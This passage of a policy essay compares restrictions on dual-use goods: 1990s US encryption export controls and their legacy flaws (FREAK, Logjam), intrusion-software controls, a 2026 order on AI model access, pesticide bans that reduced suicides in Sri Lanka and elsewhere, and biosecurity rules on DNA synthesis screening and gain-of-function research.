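- A 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

In January 1997, an attack broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At the same speed, breaking a 56-bit key would take about 26 years, and breaking a 128-bit key would take about 10²³ years, trillions of times the age of the universe. Faster attackers broke a 56-bit key later in 1997, but no plausible increase in speed could offset the factor of 10²⁶ between the times needed to break 40-bit and 128-bit keys.

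Even encryption with a 40-bit key could hinder the NSA's surveillance. An agency sifting through the world's messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one, while an ordinary computer in 1992 needed about a month to break a 40-bit key. Diffie and Landau think that any encryption on a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier. This helps explain why officials worried so much about mass-market products. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, recalled that the agency would happily have left encryption to small companies because it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit.

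### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise. Manufacturers would put a government-designed microchip, Clipper, into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls more strongly than most commercial products did, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every key, and police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. Clipper was voluntary, though the government planned to buy so many of the devices that the rest of the market would follow.

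Only two of the 320 public comments on the Clipper plan were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption. AT&T agreed to sell Clipper phones, but a trade association of 26 large computer companies criticised the plan. Opponents did not trust the government with the keys, and security researchers warned that any store of keys would attract thieves. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code that federal agents held the keys to. Clipper never sold well, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could disable the police access and keep the strong encryption.

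The administration then tried softer versions, in which private companies would hold the keys, and used export licences as the incentive. The rules loosened in stages:

| Date | What companies could export fairly easily |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
| December 1996 | 56 bits for two years, if the company was developing a way for police to recover keys; any length once it had one |
| September 1998 (announced) | 56 bits with no key recovery |
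| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, to non-government buyers outside seven countries accused of supporting terrorism |

### Bernstein's lawsuit

While the administration was bargaining with companies, Daniel Bernstein was challenging the controls in court. As a graduate student in California, Bernstein noticed that the government let people export hash functions, which are used to check whether data has changed, but not encryption. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption system. After several years without permission to publish it, he sued the State Department in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

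In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which never happened. The rules of January 2000 lifted the licensing requirement for most published source code, and the government persuaded the court that nothing remained to decide.

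The case left no binding appeal ruling, although people often cite it as having established that code is speech. Another federal judge had already dismissed a similar suit by Phil Karn, an engineer. The State Department had let Karn export a book containing encryption code but refused a licence for a disk with the same code. This distinction was easy to exploit, and in 1998 the American owner of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a 128-bit program for encrypting email, announced that a Swiss company had built its own version from a printed book.

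### Why the controls collapsed

By 1999 strong encryption was easy to find abroad. A survey that year counted more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, and at least 167 of them, about a fifth, used strong encryption. The government had replied to earlier surveys that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised. It had a point about use, since several people whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* remembered PGP, which was free and excellent, as far too hard for an ordinary person. Encryption spread when companies built it into browsers and phones, where most users never notice it, and teaching people to encrypt their email contributed little.

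Foreign supply mattered mostly as an argument for American companies, which told Congress that customers would go elsewhere. One institute forecast losses to the American economy of $35–96 billion by 2002. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the companies' pressure was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Baker agreed that the argument worked but said that nobody had examined it closely.

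Their evidence is limited because they interviewed 11 people about events more than twenty years earlier, and several had careers or causes to defend. Another limit is that they asked about key escrow, which they think the administration gave up around late 1997, while the export limits lasted another two years.

The influence of the court rulings is harder to judge. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, considered them the main reason for the retreat. McConnell said that the papers his group sent to the president never mentioned the rulings as relevant. McConnell's account is probably the better guide to the White House's reasoning, because he helped run the policy while George worked on the technical side. The lawsuits may still have affected the terms of the retreat. Diffie and Landau write that the government feared a Supreme Court defeat, and it avoided one by freeing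 published source code.

Congress probably determined when the White House relaxed the controls. By September 1999, a House bill to relax them had more than 250 co-sponsors and had passed five committees. That month the White House announced that it would do much the same by regulation, which let it keep the power to change the rules later. The bill was not certain to succeed, however, because two of the committees had rewritten it to strengthen the president's control over exports.

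Officials had also changed their minds. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies would not build strong encryption into that software while they could not export it. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thought that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, they should buy an American product rather than one the government knew nothing about. The NSA approved the new rules.

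These explanations are more compatible than the debate over them suggests. The internet created millions of customers for encryption, including the government. That demand gave companies a reason to lobby and foreign rivals a market. Without it, Bernstein's case might have remained a dispute about one student's program.

### What the delay may have bought

The government never claimed that it could keep strong encryption from everyone. Its officials argued that criminals must eventually deal with banks, airlines and other ordinary businesses, and that police could learn a good deal if those businesses used systems the authorities could read. They pointed out that criminals had kept using telephones for decades after police began to tap them, because telephones were convenient. This argument is reasonable, since a restriction can still help police catch criminals who don't take care to evade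 it.

Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls but judge that they succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Low demand made much of that success easy, as it did for the bans on human cloning. The 1990s were a harder test, and the controls probably kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for most of the decade. During that time, the NSA could read messages that it otherwise could not have read.

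Outsiders can't tell how much those messages were worth, because the agency keeps its successes secret. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and defended Clipper, later said that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Baker maintains that the criminal and terrorist misuse the NSA predicted has now arrived. If so, the controls postponed the problem without giving the police another way to deal with it. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested more in covert methods after losing the public argument. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption.

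### The bill in 2015

To sell abroad in the 1990s, companies built a weak "export-grade" mode into the software that secures web connections. Many never removed it, and in March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that used it.

A browser begins a secure connection by listing the kinds of encryption it can use. In a FREAK attack, someone who controlled part of the network changed this list to include only export-grade encryption. A server that still supported export-grade encryption replied with a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys need more bits than the keys described above because attackers have a quicker method than trying every key. Many browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker then broke the key and could read or alter everything sent over the connection, including passwords.

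Researchers broke an export key for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The key belonged to the NSA's public website. Servers usually kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so breaking it once could expose many visitors.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to see how many servers still accepted export-grade RSA:

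| Servers using HTTPS, the secure web protocol | 3 March 2015 | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Those with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All of them | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Those at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The figures are for servers that were open to attack, and nobody knows how many criminals exploited them. The victim also had to be using a vulnerable browser, and the attacker had to be on the network between that browser and the server.

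The uneven fall suggests that warnings work faster when a few experts control many of the affected systems. Durumeric and colleagues published a testing tool and a list of popular sites at risk, and browser makers issued fixes. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*, thought that most of the affected servers with trusted certificates belonged to content distribution networks, which deliver web pages for many sites. A few companies could therefore fix many servers within days. The popular domains had many separate owners and barely improved in the first week.

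Logjam followed in May and attacked a different method of agreeing on keys, called Diffie-Hellman. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the top million domains still supported the export-grade version. Most of these sites used one of the same two prime numbers. After a week of calculation on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

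Kehl and colleagues blame both flaws directly on the export rules. That is mostly fair, since nobody would have built the weak mode without them. But the rules had changed fifteen years earlier, and server operators had kept it so that outdated software could still connect. A government that repeals a restriction can't also remove the weakened products people have already installed.

### Intrusion software

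Governments tried export controls on code again in 2013, this time on software for breaking into computers. Journalists and researchers had reported that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it on dissidents. In response, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to their common list. Each member then had to write the change into its own rules.

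The definition of intrusion software covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's defences, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls applied to the systems that create, deliver or operate this software and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the software itself.

Security researchers objected that the controls on intrusion software described their own work. Researchers often prove that a program has a flaw by writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. Companies hire testers to attack their networks with similar tools. Wassenaar rules exempt information that is already public, but researchers normally report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. Under a strict reading, an American who found a flaw in a German product might have needed a licence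 to explain it to the manufacturer.

The United States proposed its version of the rule in May 2015. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that rewarded people for finding flaws in phones. The Commerce Department abandoned the draft, and the government went back to negotiate with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technical information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the software controls to tools that command and control intrusion software. The United States adopted the controls in 2021.

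The revision solved much of the researchers' problem by taking into account what people were doing with the code. An exploit that a researcher sends to a manufacturer may be identical to one inside a spyware product, so no technical definition could have separated them. There is less evidence that the controls reduced abuse. Licensing protects dissidents only if the government that issues the licences wants to protect them. Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company, in 2016, but Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed exports of the spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

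### Encryption as a precedent for AI

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use the encryption controls as a precedent for such orders. They say the controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressure grew. They draw the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy for almost nothing, and say that open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, raise the same problem. They add that experts who know how to build advanced models can move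 abroad. It is fair to say that the controls failed in the 1990s, but this account leaves out the four decades in which few people wanted what the controls restricted.

The comparison with encryption is weakest for training new models. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and the Swiss company rebuilt PGP from a book. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski call the working unit of advanced AI in 2026, costs $3–5 billion. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models. Encryption had no such chokepoint, so its history is poor evidence that limits on chips would fail.

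Restricting chips may still become a less effective way to keep rivals from reaching a given level of ability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model three years later would take about one twenty-third of the original computing power. Chip controls could then delay rivals without stopping them, much as the 40-bit limit did.

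The June 2026 order also differed from the encryption controls in that the government could cut off users within days. Customers in the 1990s had their own copies of the software, whereas Anthropic's models ran on computers that the company could switch off. Both restrictions were meant for foreigners, but the 40-bit limit left many Americans with weak encryption, and the June order left Americans without the models.

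## Hazardous pesticides: safer handling compared with bans

Pesticides protect harvests, but 110,000 to 168,000 people die each year after deliberately poisoning themselves with them, according to *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024). That is about one in five suicides worldwide. These deaths are particularly common in rural parts of poorer countries, where small farmers keep pesticides at home. Governments, companies and charities have tried both to promote safer handling and to remove the most dangerous products, and researchers have measured how poisonings and deaths changed.

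People who poison themselves with pesticides intend harm, so their deaths are not the result of careless use, but they often act during a short crisis, unlike typical deliberate misusers. Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, write that a greater share of suicides in poorer countries are impulsive acts with little or no intent to die. Fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves go on to die by suicide. Replacing a very toxic product with a milder one can therefore save many lives even if it prevents no attempts.

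### Training farmers and sellers

Pesticide manufacturers have long promoted training. In 1991 their international federation launched a "safe use" campaign, with pilot projects in Guatemala, Kenya and Thailand that taught farmers to handle pesticides more carefully. Independent evaluations are scarce. Douglas Murray and Peter Taylor, two American sociologists, examined the Guatemalan project in 2000 and found little support for the industry's claims of success. They also criticised its reliance on training and protective clothing, which safety engineers rank as the least reliable measures.

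Training in careful handling mainly helps prevent accidents, which cause few of the severe poisonings. In *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017) recorded 1,252 cases of pesticide self-poisoning among people aged 14 or over during three years in one farming area of Sri Lanka, but only 13 accidental or work-related cases that needed hospital treatment. Perfect handling would have prevented about 1% of these cases. Hospital counts miss milder poisonings and slow damage to health, so they may understate the benefit of training.

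Sri Lanka also requires people who sell pesticides to take a one-day course and pass a written examination, according to *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning*. The course covers labels, storage and toxicity, but not how to recognise a customer who may be at risk of suicide.

Training in integrated pest management has had better results, though for a different purpose. It teaches farmers to combine several methods of pest control and use less pesticide. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) reports that such programmes in Sri Lanka greatly reduced pesticide use and raised yields. It probably helped that farmers had something to gain from following the advice. These results do not show whether fewer people died.

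### The locked-storage trial

Manufacturers, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention promoted locked storage for pesticides. Hawton, Ratnayeke and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation of acceptability and use of lockable storage devices for pesticides*, gave lockable boxes to 400 Sri Lankan households, only 1.8% of which said they had locked up their pesticides before receiving them. Farmers in such pilot studies liked the boxes, but researchers' repeated visits may have encouraged them to use the locks. The pilots were also too small to show whether locks prevented poisonings.

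Pearson and colleagues then ran a much larger trial in 180 villages with about 53,000 households. A computer program assigned 90 villages to receive lockable containers and 90 to carry on as usual. Assigning whole villages, a method called cluster randomisation, reduced the risk that containers would end up in the comparison group. The researchers gave containers to 20,457 households that farmed or had recently used pesticides, and demonstrated how to install and use them. They also put up posters and gave reminders at farmers' meetings every six months. The staff who searched hospital, police and coroners' records for poisoning cases did not know which villages had containers.

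| Result after three years | Villages with containers | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed households that locked up pesticides at least sometimes | 53% | 5% |
| Cases of pesticide self-poisoning | 611 | 641 |
| Cases per 100,000 people per year | 293 | 318 |
| Deaths from self-harm of any kind | 82 | 67 |

The poisoning figures cover people aged 14 or over. After adjustment for differences between the villages, the rate of self-poisoning was 7% lower with containers (95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore found no clear effect, though a modest benefit is possible and a large one unlikely. The difference in deaths could also be due to chance.

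Poor compliance may be only part of the explanation. Nearly half the surveyed households in the container villages were not locking up their pesticides by the end, but the containers worked no better in the first year, when 72% of households in five closely watched villages said they were using them. Pearson and colleagues point out that locked storage requires lifelong effort from a family, including hiding the key from a relative who may be at risk.

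Locked storage combines equipment with advice, so this did not test education alone. The result gives little reason to expect storage advice to work better by itself, because a physical barrier normally protects people better than a reminder. It is not evidence about other kinds of teaching, such as training people to help a neighbour through a crisis.

### Sri Lanka's bans

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose from about 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, one of the highest in the world. The government already had the legal power to act, because a law of 1980 let it regulate the import and sale of pesticides. It used that power in several stages:

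- **Mid-1980s to 1995.** The government banned two highly toxic insecticides in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had removed the last insecticides of their chemical family in the WHO's most hazardous class.
- **1998.** It banned another insecticide, which had replaced them and was causing many deaths.
- **2008 to 2011.** It phased out three products that had caused 75% of fatal pesticide poisonings in a large hospital study. Officials cut the import quotas by a third each year.

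By 2015 Sri Lanka's suicide rate had fallen to about 14 per 100,000, roughly 70% below its peak. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* (Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that 93,000 lives were saved, mainly through pesticide regulation.

The 93,000 figure depends on what would have happened without the bans, which nobody can observe. Over the same period, Sri Lanka's 1998 national suicide prevention strategy, described in *Prospective policy analysis*, also aimed to help more people survive poisoning, remove legal barriers to their care and teach the public less harmful ways to use pesticides. The bans probably deserve much of the credit, but not necessarily all of it.

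### Separating the bans from other causes

Researchers estimate the effect of Sri Lanka's pesticide bans by projecting the earlier suicide trend forward and comparing it with what happened. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) did this for the 2008–2011 bans, using police data from 2001 to 2010 to predict the number of suicides in each of the next five years. In 2015 there were 937 (51%) fewer pesticide suicides than predicted, and 495 (14%) fewer suicides overall.

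The gap between 937 and 495 suggests that some people used other methods instead. Knipe and colleagues put suicides by other methods 23% above the prediction in their table, but 43% above it in their text. The lower figure, equal to 394 deaths, fits their other results better. By either figure, the increase offset only part of the fall in pesticide suicides.

A projection can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. Knipe and colleagues checked several. Unemployment was falling, but too steadily to explain a sudden drop. Alcohol consumption rose, which would be expected to increase suicides. Total pesticide use fell and then partly recovered, while pesticide suicides kept falling. *Policymaking ‘under the radar’* cites an analysis of 30 years of data in which the suicide rate followed pesticide regulation more closely than it followed employment, divorce or civil conflict.

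Better hospital care is harder to rule out as an explanation. After the bans of the 1990s, the number of pesticide poisonings reaching hospitals in one province did not fall, but fewer patients died. Either less toxic products or better treatment could have caused this.

Noghrehchi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of bans from that of better medical care, using records of 79,780 people admitted to ten hospitals for self-poisoning between 2002 and 2019. The share of pesticide patients who died fell from 10.9% before 2008 to 3.9% from 2012 onwards. In their statistical model, most of this decline was a sudden drop, whereas improvements in care tend to be gradual. However, they left out 2008 to 2011, when the bans were taking effect, so the drop spans four years in which care could also have improved.

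Their best evidence comes from a later period, 2013 to 2016, when the government restricted four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Self-poisoning did not fall, and deaths per pesticide case roughly doubled by the model's estimate. Better hospitals cannot explain that rise, and Noghrehchi and colleagues favour the explanation that people switched to more toxic products. Their study had no control group because the bans covered the whole country.

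### Evidence from other countries

In 2017 David Gunnell and colleagues published a review of 27 studies from 16 countries. The University of Bristol's summary of the review, *Highly hazardous pesticides*, reports that national bans reduced pesticide suicides in five of the six countries where researchers had evaluated them, all except Greece. Total suicides fell in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and South Korea. The evidence on milder sales restrictions, such as selling only to licensed users, was too weak to support a conclusion.

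Most of the evidence on bans was also weak. Rubbo and colleagues note that only five of the 27 studies properly accounted for trends that had begun before the rules changed. In Taiwan, for example, the rate of pesticide suicide fell by 67% between 1987 and 2010, but the farming workforce shrank by 66% over the same period, according to *Effect of prohibiting the use of Paraquat on pesticide-associated mortality*. Most of Taiwan's bans came after the largest fall and left out the product that caused the most deaths. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the bans with a decline they probably did little to cause.

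Rubbo and colleagues updated the review with nine newer studies, all from Asia. Pesticide suicides fell in every one. In the six studies that accounted for earlier trends, the reductions ranged from 28% to 60.5%. The effect on total suicides varied more:

| Place | Change in pesticide suicides | Change in all suicides |
|---|---|---|
| China, to 2018 | −60.5% | −45.1% |
| Taiwan, after a new ban, 2020 | −44% | −7% |
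| Kerala, an Indian state, to 2015 | −48.3% | +3% |

The smaller the share of suicides that involve pesticides, the less a ban can reduce the total. In Taiwan that share was only about 12% before the new ban, so even a large reduction in pesticide suicides had a small effect on the total. Bans probably do not explain all of China's 45% fall, since pesticide suicides in its most urban areas were already declining and did not fall faster after the bans. Only one of the nine studies had a low risk of bias in every respect.

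*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a December 2025 overview of reviews, reports one review's conclusion that bans worked better than licensing requirements. It rates five of the nine pesticide reviews it covers as critically low in quality. The research consistently supports bans, but many of the reviews draw on the same studies, so the evidence is weaker than the number of reviews makes it look.

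South Korea began removing several highly toxic pesticides in late 2011. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month before the ban to 81 a month over the next 12 years. They were already falling before the ban, partly because fewer people worked on farms. After allowing for that trend, Kim and colleagues estimate that the ban prevented 10,846 deaths. The 95% confidence interval runs from 567 additional deaths to 29,715 prevented, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A version of the model based only on pre-ban data gave a similar estimate, with an interval from 793 to 26,700 deaths prevented.

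Total suicides in South Korea averaged about 1,120 a month both before and after the ban. Another method had become more common, but its rise began in August 2008, more than three years before the ban, and mostly involved younger people. Kim and colleagues therefore doubt that people switched to it because of the ban. They found that the trend in total suicides turned downwards after the ban, but it is hard to say how much the ban contributed because so much else was changing.

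### Lost harvests

Some agronomists and the pesticide industry warned that bans would reduce harvests or raise food prices. Manuweera and colleagues tested this for the Sri Lankan bans of 1995 and 1998. They compared the country's yields from 1980 to 2005 with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and examined rice and 13 vegetable crops separately. Yields varied from year to year but did not drop after the bans. The cost of growing rice rose steadily, without a jump at either ban, and a later increase coincided with more expensive fuel and a weaker currency.

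This was a fairly demanding test, because two of the banned insecticides had made up 60–75% of Sri Lanka's imports of their chemical family. The Ministry of Agriculture coordinated the bans and checked that farmers had an affordable alternative for each crop. Manuweera worked for the government office that regulates pesticides, so he was partly judging his own employer's policy. The study also could not detect small losses, since rainfall, soil and crop variety affect yields far more than the choice of insecticide. Manuweera and his colleagues warn that switching to newer, safer types of insecticide could cost farmers significantly more.

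In 2021 the Sri Lankan government imposed a much broader ban, abruptly stopping imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides to make all of the country's farming organic. Harvests fell sharply, and the government abandoned the policy within months. The lack of fertiliser probably caused most of the losses, but the episode shows how much the earlier bans depended on leaving farmers with alternatives.

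### When another product takes over

When a pesticide is banned, farmers usually buy another, which people in crisis then find at home. The ban succeeds if the replacement is much less toxic, but if it is about as toxic, people die from the replacement instead, as they did in Sri Lanka between 1995 and 1998.

It happened again to some extent after 2008. Weerasinghe and colleagues studied 193 pesticide suicides in one rural district between 2011 and 2016. Two insecticides that had caused 7% of pesticide suicides in an earlier hospital study accounted for 56% of those in which investigators identified the product. The product was unknown in almost half the cases, so the true share is uncertain. Pesticide suicides were falling nationally, so a larger share doesn't mean more deaths overall. But Weerasinghe and colleagues think the national decline would have been faster if the government had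 not withdrawn a less toxic insecticide in 2014, which pushed farmers towards these two.

Regulators therefore have to keep checking which products are causing deaths. Before they ban another product, they also need to know what farmers will use instead. One of the two newer insecticides was the only product that Sri Lanka's official guidance recommended for controlling a fly that attacks pumpkins and cucumbers.

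### Why the bans could work

Sri Lanka could control insecticides at a chokepoint that the encryption controls lacked. Insecticides cannot be copied like software, and they reached users through importers and shops that the government already regulated. Officials could phase out a product by reducing import quotas, without searching farms or persuading millions of people to change their habits. The effect was not immediate because some old stock remained in homes and shops.

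Farmers also had little reason to evade the bans, because other products protected their crops at a similar price. In terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the bans prevented a great deal of harm while barely hindering legitimate use. Many of the people at risk acted on impulse with whatever was at hand, whereas fraudsters and spies look for ways around a restriction. A ban could therefore save lives even if it didn't stop people determined to obtain a particular product.

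## Life-science and chemical research: trained scientists and controlled materials

Much of what makes a biological or chemical attack possible is knowledge, which regulators can't stop at a port as Sri Lanka's could stop a dangerous insecticide. It spreads through journals and the people who learn it, and vaccine makers need it too. Governments have let most of it circulate freely, but they ban its use for weapons, control some of the materials and services needed to turn it into something physical, and expect trained scientists to notice the remaining risks.

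### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars countries from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and amount suit that purpose.

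Both treaties rely on the general purpose criterion, which bans a substance for hostile purposes but leaves it legal for others. For example, water companies may use chlorine as a disinfectant, but it counts as a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. The criterion is broader than a ban on use alone because it also forbids making or storing a substance for a hostile purpose.

The chemical weapons treaty also covers newly invented weapons. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent that was not on any of the treaty's lists of substances for inspection. The treaty already outlawed the attack, and its members updated the lists in 2019.

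The drawback is that outsiders can't easily observe a purpose. Between 1997 and 2000, American researchers rebuilt Soviet bomblets designed to spread biological weapons. The US government called the project defensive, but The Conversation notes that it might have violated the biological weapons treaty.

The chemical treaty handles this problem better because it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Even so, OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on towns after Syria joined the treaty in 2013. The biological treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

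### Controlling chemicals and DNA orders

Materials are easier to observe than purposes. The Australia Group, which The Conversation describes as 42 nations, coordinates export controls on materials that could go into chemical weapons, including precursors, the ingredients used to make other chemicals. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from imported ingredients. Most precursors have ordinary industrial customers, so officials have to ask who is buying and why, in effect applying the general purpose criterion to each order.

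Research findings are a poor fit for this kind of licensing. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the US National Academies rejected export controls for managing dual-use research in the life sciences in reports from 2004 and 2017. Policymakers have paid more attention to DNA synthesis. A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence, a string of letters, to a company that makes the DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls this step the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material.

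A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match, it looks more closely at the buyer but may still complete the sale, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order such sequences.

DNA suppliers at first screened orders voluntarily. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, which alerted companies to the danger. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. Some companies started screening in the late 2000s, and the US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010.

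Under a 2024 White House policy, federal grant holders were to buy DNA for their funded projects only from companies that complied with screening requirements, starting in April 2025. In May 2025 the next administration ordered a revision by August, but the new policy did not appear until 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

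Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted whether the agency in charge would get enough money. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover other ways of altering organisms. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural epidemics too.

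The policy's reach depends on who receives federal money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. The share of orders under the rules may be smaller, because an organisation with a federal grant can also buy DNA for private projects. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close the gap. A Senate bill from early 2026 would do so by requiring gene synthesis companies to screen all orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). That June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

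Software companies led the fight against export controls on encryption, but Mehta and Hopkins find that DNA suppliers broadly support a legal duty to screen. One reason may be that the large suppliers already pay for screening while some smaller competitors don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench the large suppliers.

The American rules may also affect suppliers abroad, because American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers will have to screen if they want to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The European Union is considering a mandate with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, while Britain has only voluntary guidance.

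Screening can have a good Misuse-Use Tradeoff if honest customers hardly notice it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, and the absence of a known disaster is weak evidence that it works, because few people are known to have attempted an attack. Lists of dangerous sequences, like lists of dangerous chemicals, can go out of date. Mehta and Hopkins expect this to happen quickly as AI tools generate new sequences.

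### Pausing and banning risky experiments

Funding rules can stop an experiment before it produces results that others could copy. They mainly cover gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists use this research to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines, but an accident or theft could start the kind of epidemic they hope to prevent.

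In 2014 the US government paused its funding for some of this work. According to The Conversation, the pause initially stopped 18 studies, and all of them could resume under guidance issued in January 2017. The guidance allowed a risky experiment only if no other method could answer the question and the benefits exceeded the risks. A broader policy followed in 2024, and participants at a national workshop that October complained that it was long, repetitive and hard to interpret.

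The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced these rules in July 2026 and bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban covers experiments that could seriously harm society and that are meant to produce, do produce, or have a substantial risk of producing any of seven listed outcomes. These include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. Borderline proposals go to an independent review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.

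Under the policy, unlike under the general purpose criterion, a scientist with an entirely peaceful purpose can lose a grant because of what the experiment might produce. That makes sense for accidents, since a virus that escapes from a vaccine laboratory is as infectious as one a terrorist releases. But it also stops more legitimate research than a ban on hostile purposes would.

Restrictions have already delayed some research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects that funders paused in 2025 are still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, kept flagged work paused until detailed guidance and the review body were in place.

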